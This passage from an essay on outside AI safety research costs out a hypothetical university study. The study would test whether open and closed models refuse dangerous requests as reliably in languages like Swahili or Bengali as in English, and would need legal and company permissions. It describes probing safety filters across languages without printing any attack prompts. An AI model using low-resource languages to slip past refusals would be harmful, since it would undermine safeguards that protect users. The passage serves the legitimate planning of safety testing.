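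Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that much outside testing used Meta's Llama models, partly because nobody could lose access for testing a downloaded copy. But a flaw in an open model may not exist in a closed one, and vice versa. The supply of open models also depends on companies' business plans, and in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

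### A study by five people

A university group of five might want to know whether models refuse dangerous requests as reliably in Swahili or Bengali as in English. It would write 300 requests, translate them into five other languages, and send each version ten times to each of two open and two closed models, producing 72,000 responses. An automated grader would mark them all, and people would check one in ten.

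| Item | Cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Five staff for six months | $200,000 | $80,000 a year each |
| Translation | $15,000 | 1,500 translations at $10 |
| Human checks | $7,200 | 7,200 responses, two minutes each, $30 an hour |
| Chips for the open models | $3,200 | 16 chips for 100 hours at $2 |
| Fees for the closed models | $720 | 36,000 responses at 2 cents |
| Legal advice and secure storage | $8,000 | |
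| **Total** | **$234,120** | |

Chips and model fees come to less than 2 per cent of the budget. The AI Safety Fund's first $10 million would pay for about 42 studies of this size, and OpenAI's $7.5 million for about 32. If one of the closed models is Claude, the $1,000 in credits that Anthropic was offering safety researchers in 2025 would more than cover Claude's $360 share of the fees. But Anthropic's standard usage policies apply to those credits, so receiving the credits doesn't give the group permission to send the requests.

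The group needs only ordinary accounts to count refusals. To learn whether the model or a separate filter refused, it has to ask each company for grey-box access to the filter's responses. It should also ask for a version of the model that won't change during the test. If a company won't promise one, the group can send prompts in the different languages in mixed order, so that an update halfway through affects all the languages about equally.

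Before sending anything, the group needs approval from the university's ethics board and a lawyer's reading of both companies' terms. It then writes to each company with the accounts, dates and types of request it plans to use. In a good reply, the company would promise in writing not to sue the group or suspend its accounts, and would allow publication after 90 days even if the results are embarrassing. The promise can't prevent a prosecution, so the group must drop any request whose answer would be illegal to produce. If a defence agency is funding the work, the group may need OpenAI's prior approval under its terms, and Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it.

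With the 90-day wait, the results appear at least nine months after the study begins. Both companies may have replaced their models by then, so the group should keep the test ready to run again. If neither company grants permission, the group can still test the open models and publish the method, but it will not know whether the closed models have the same weakness.
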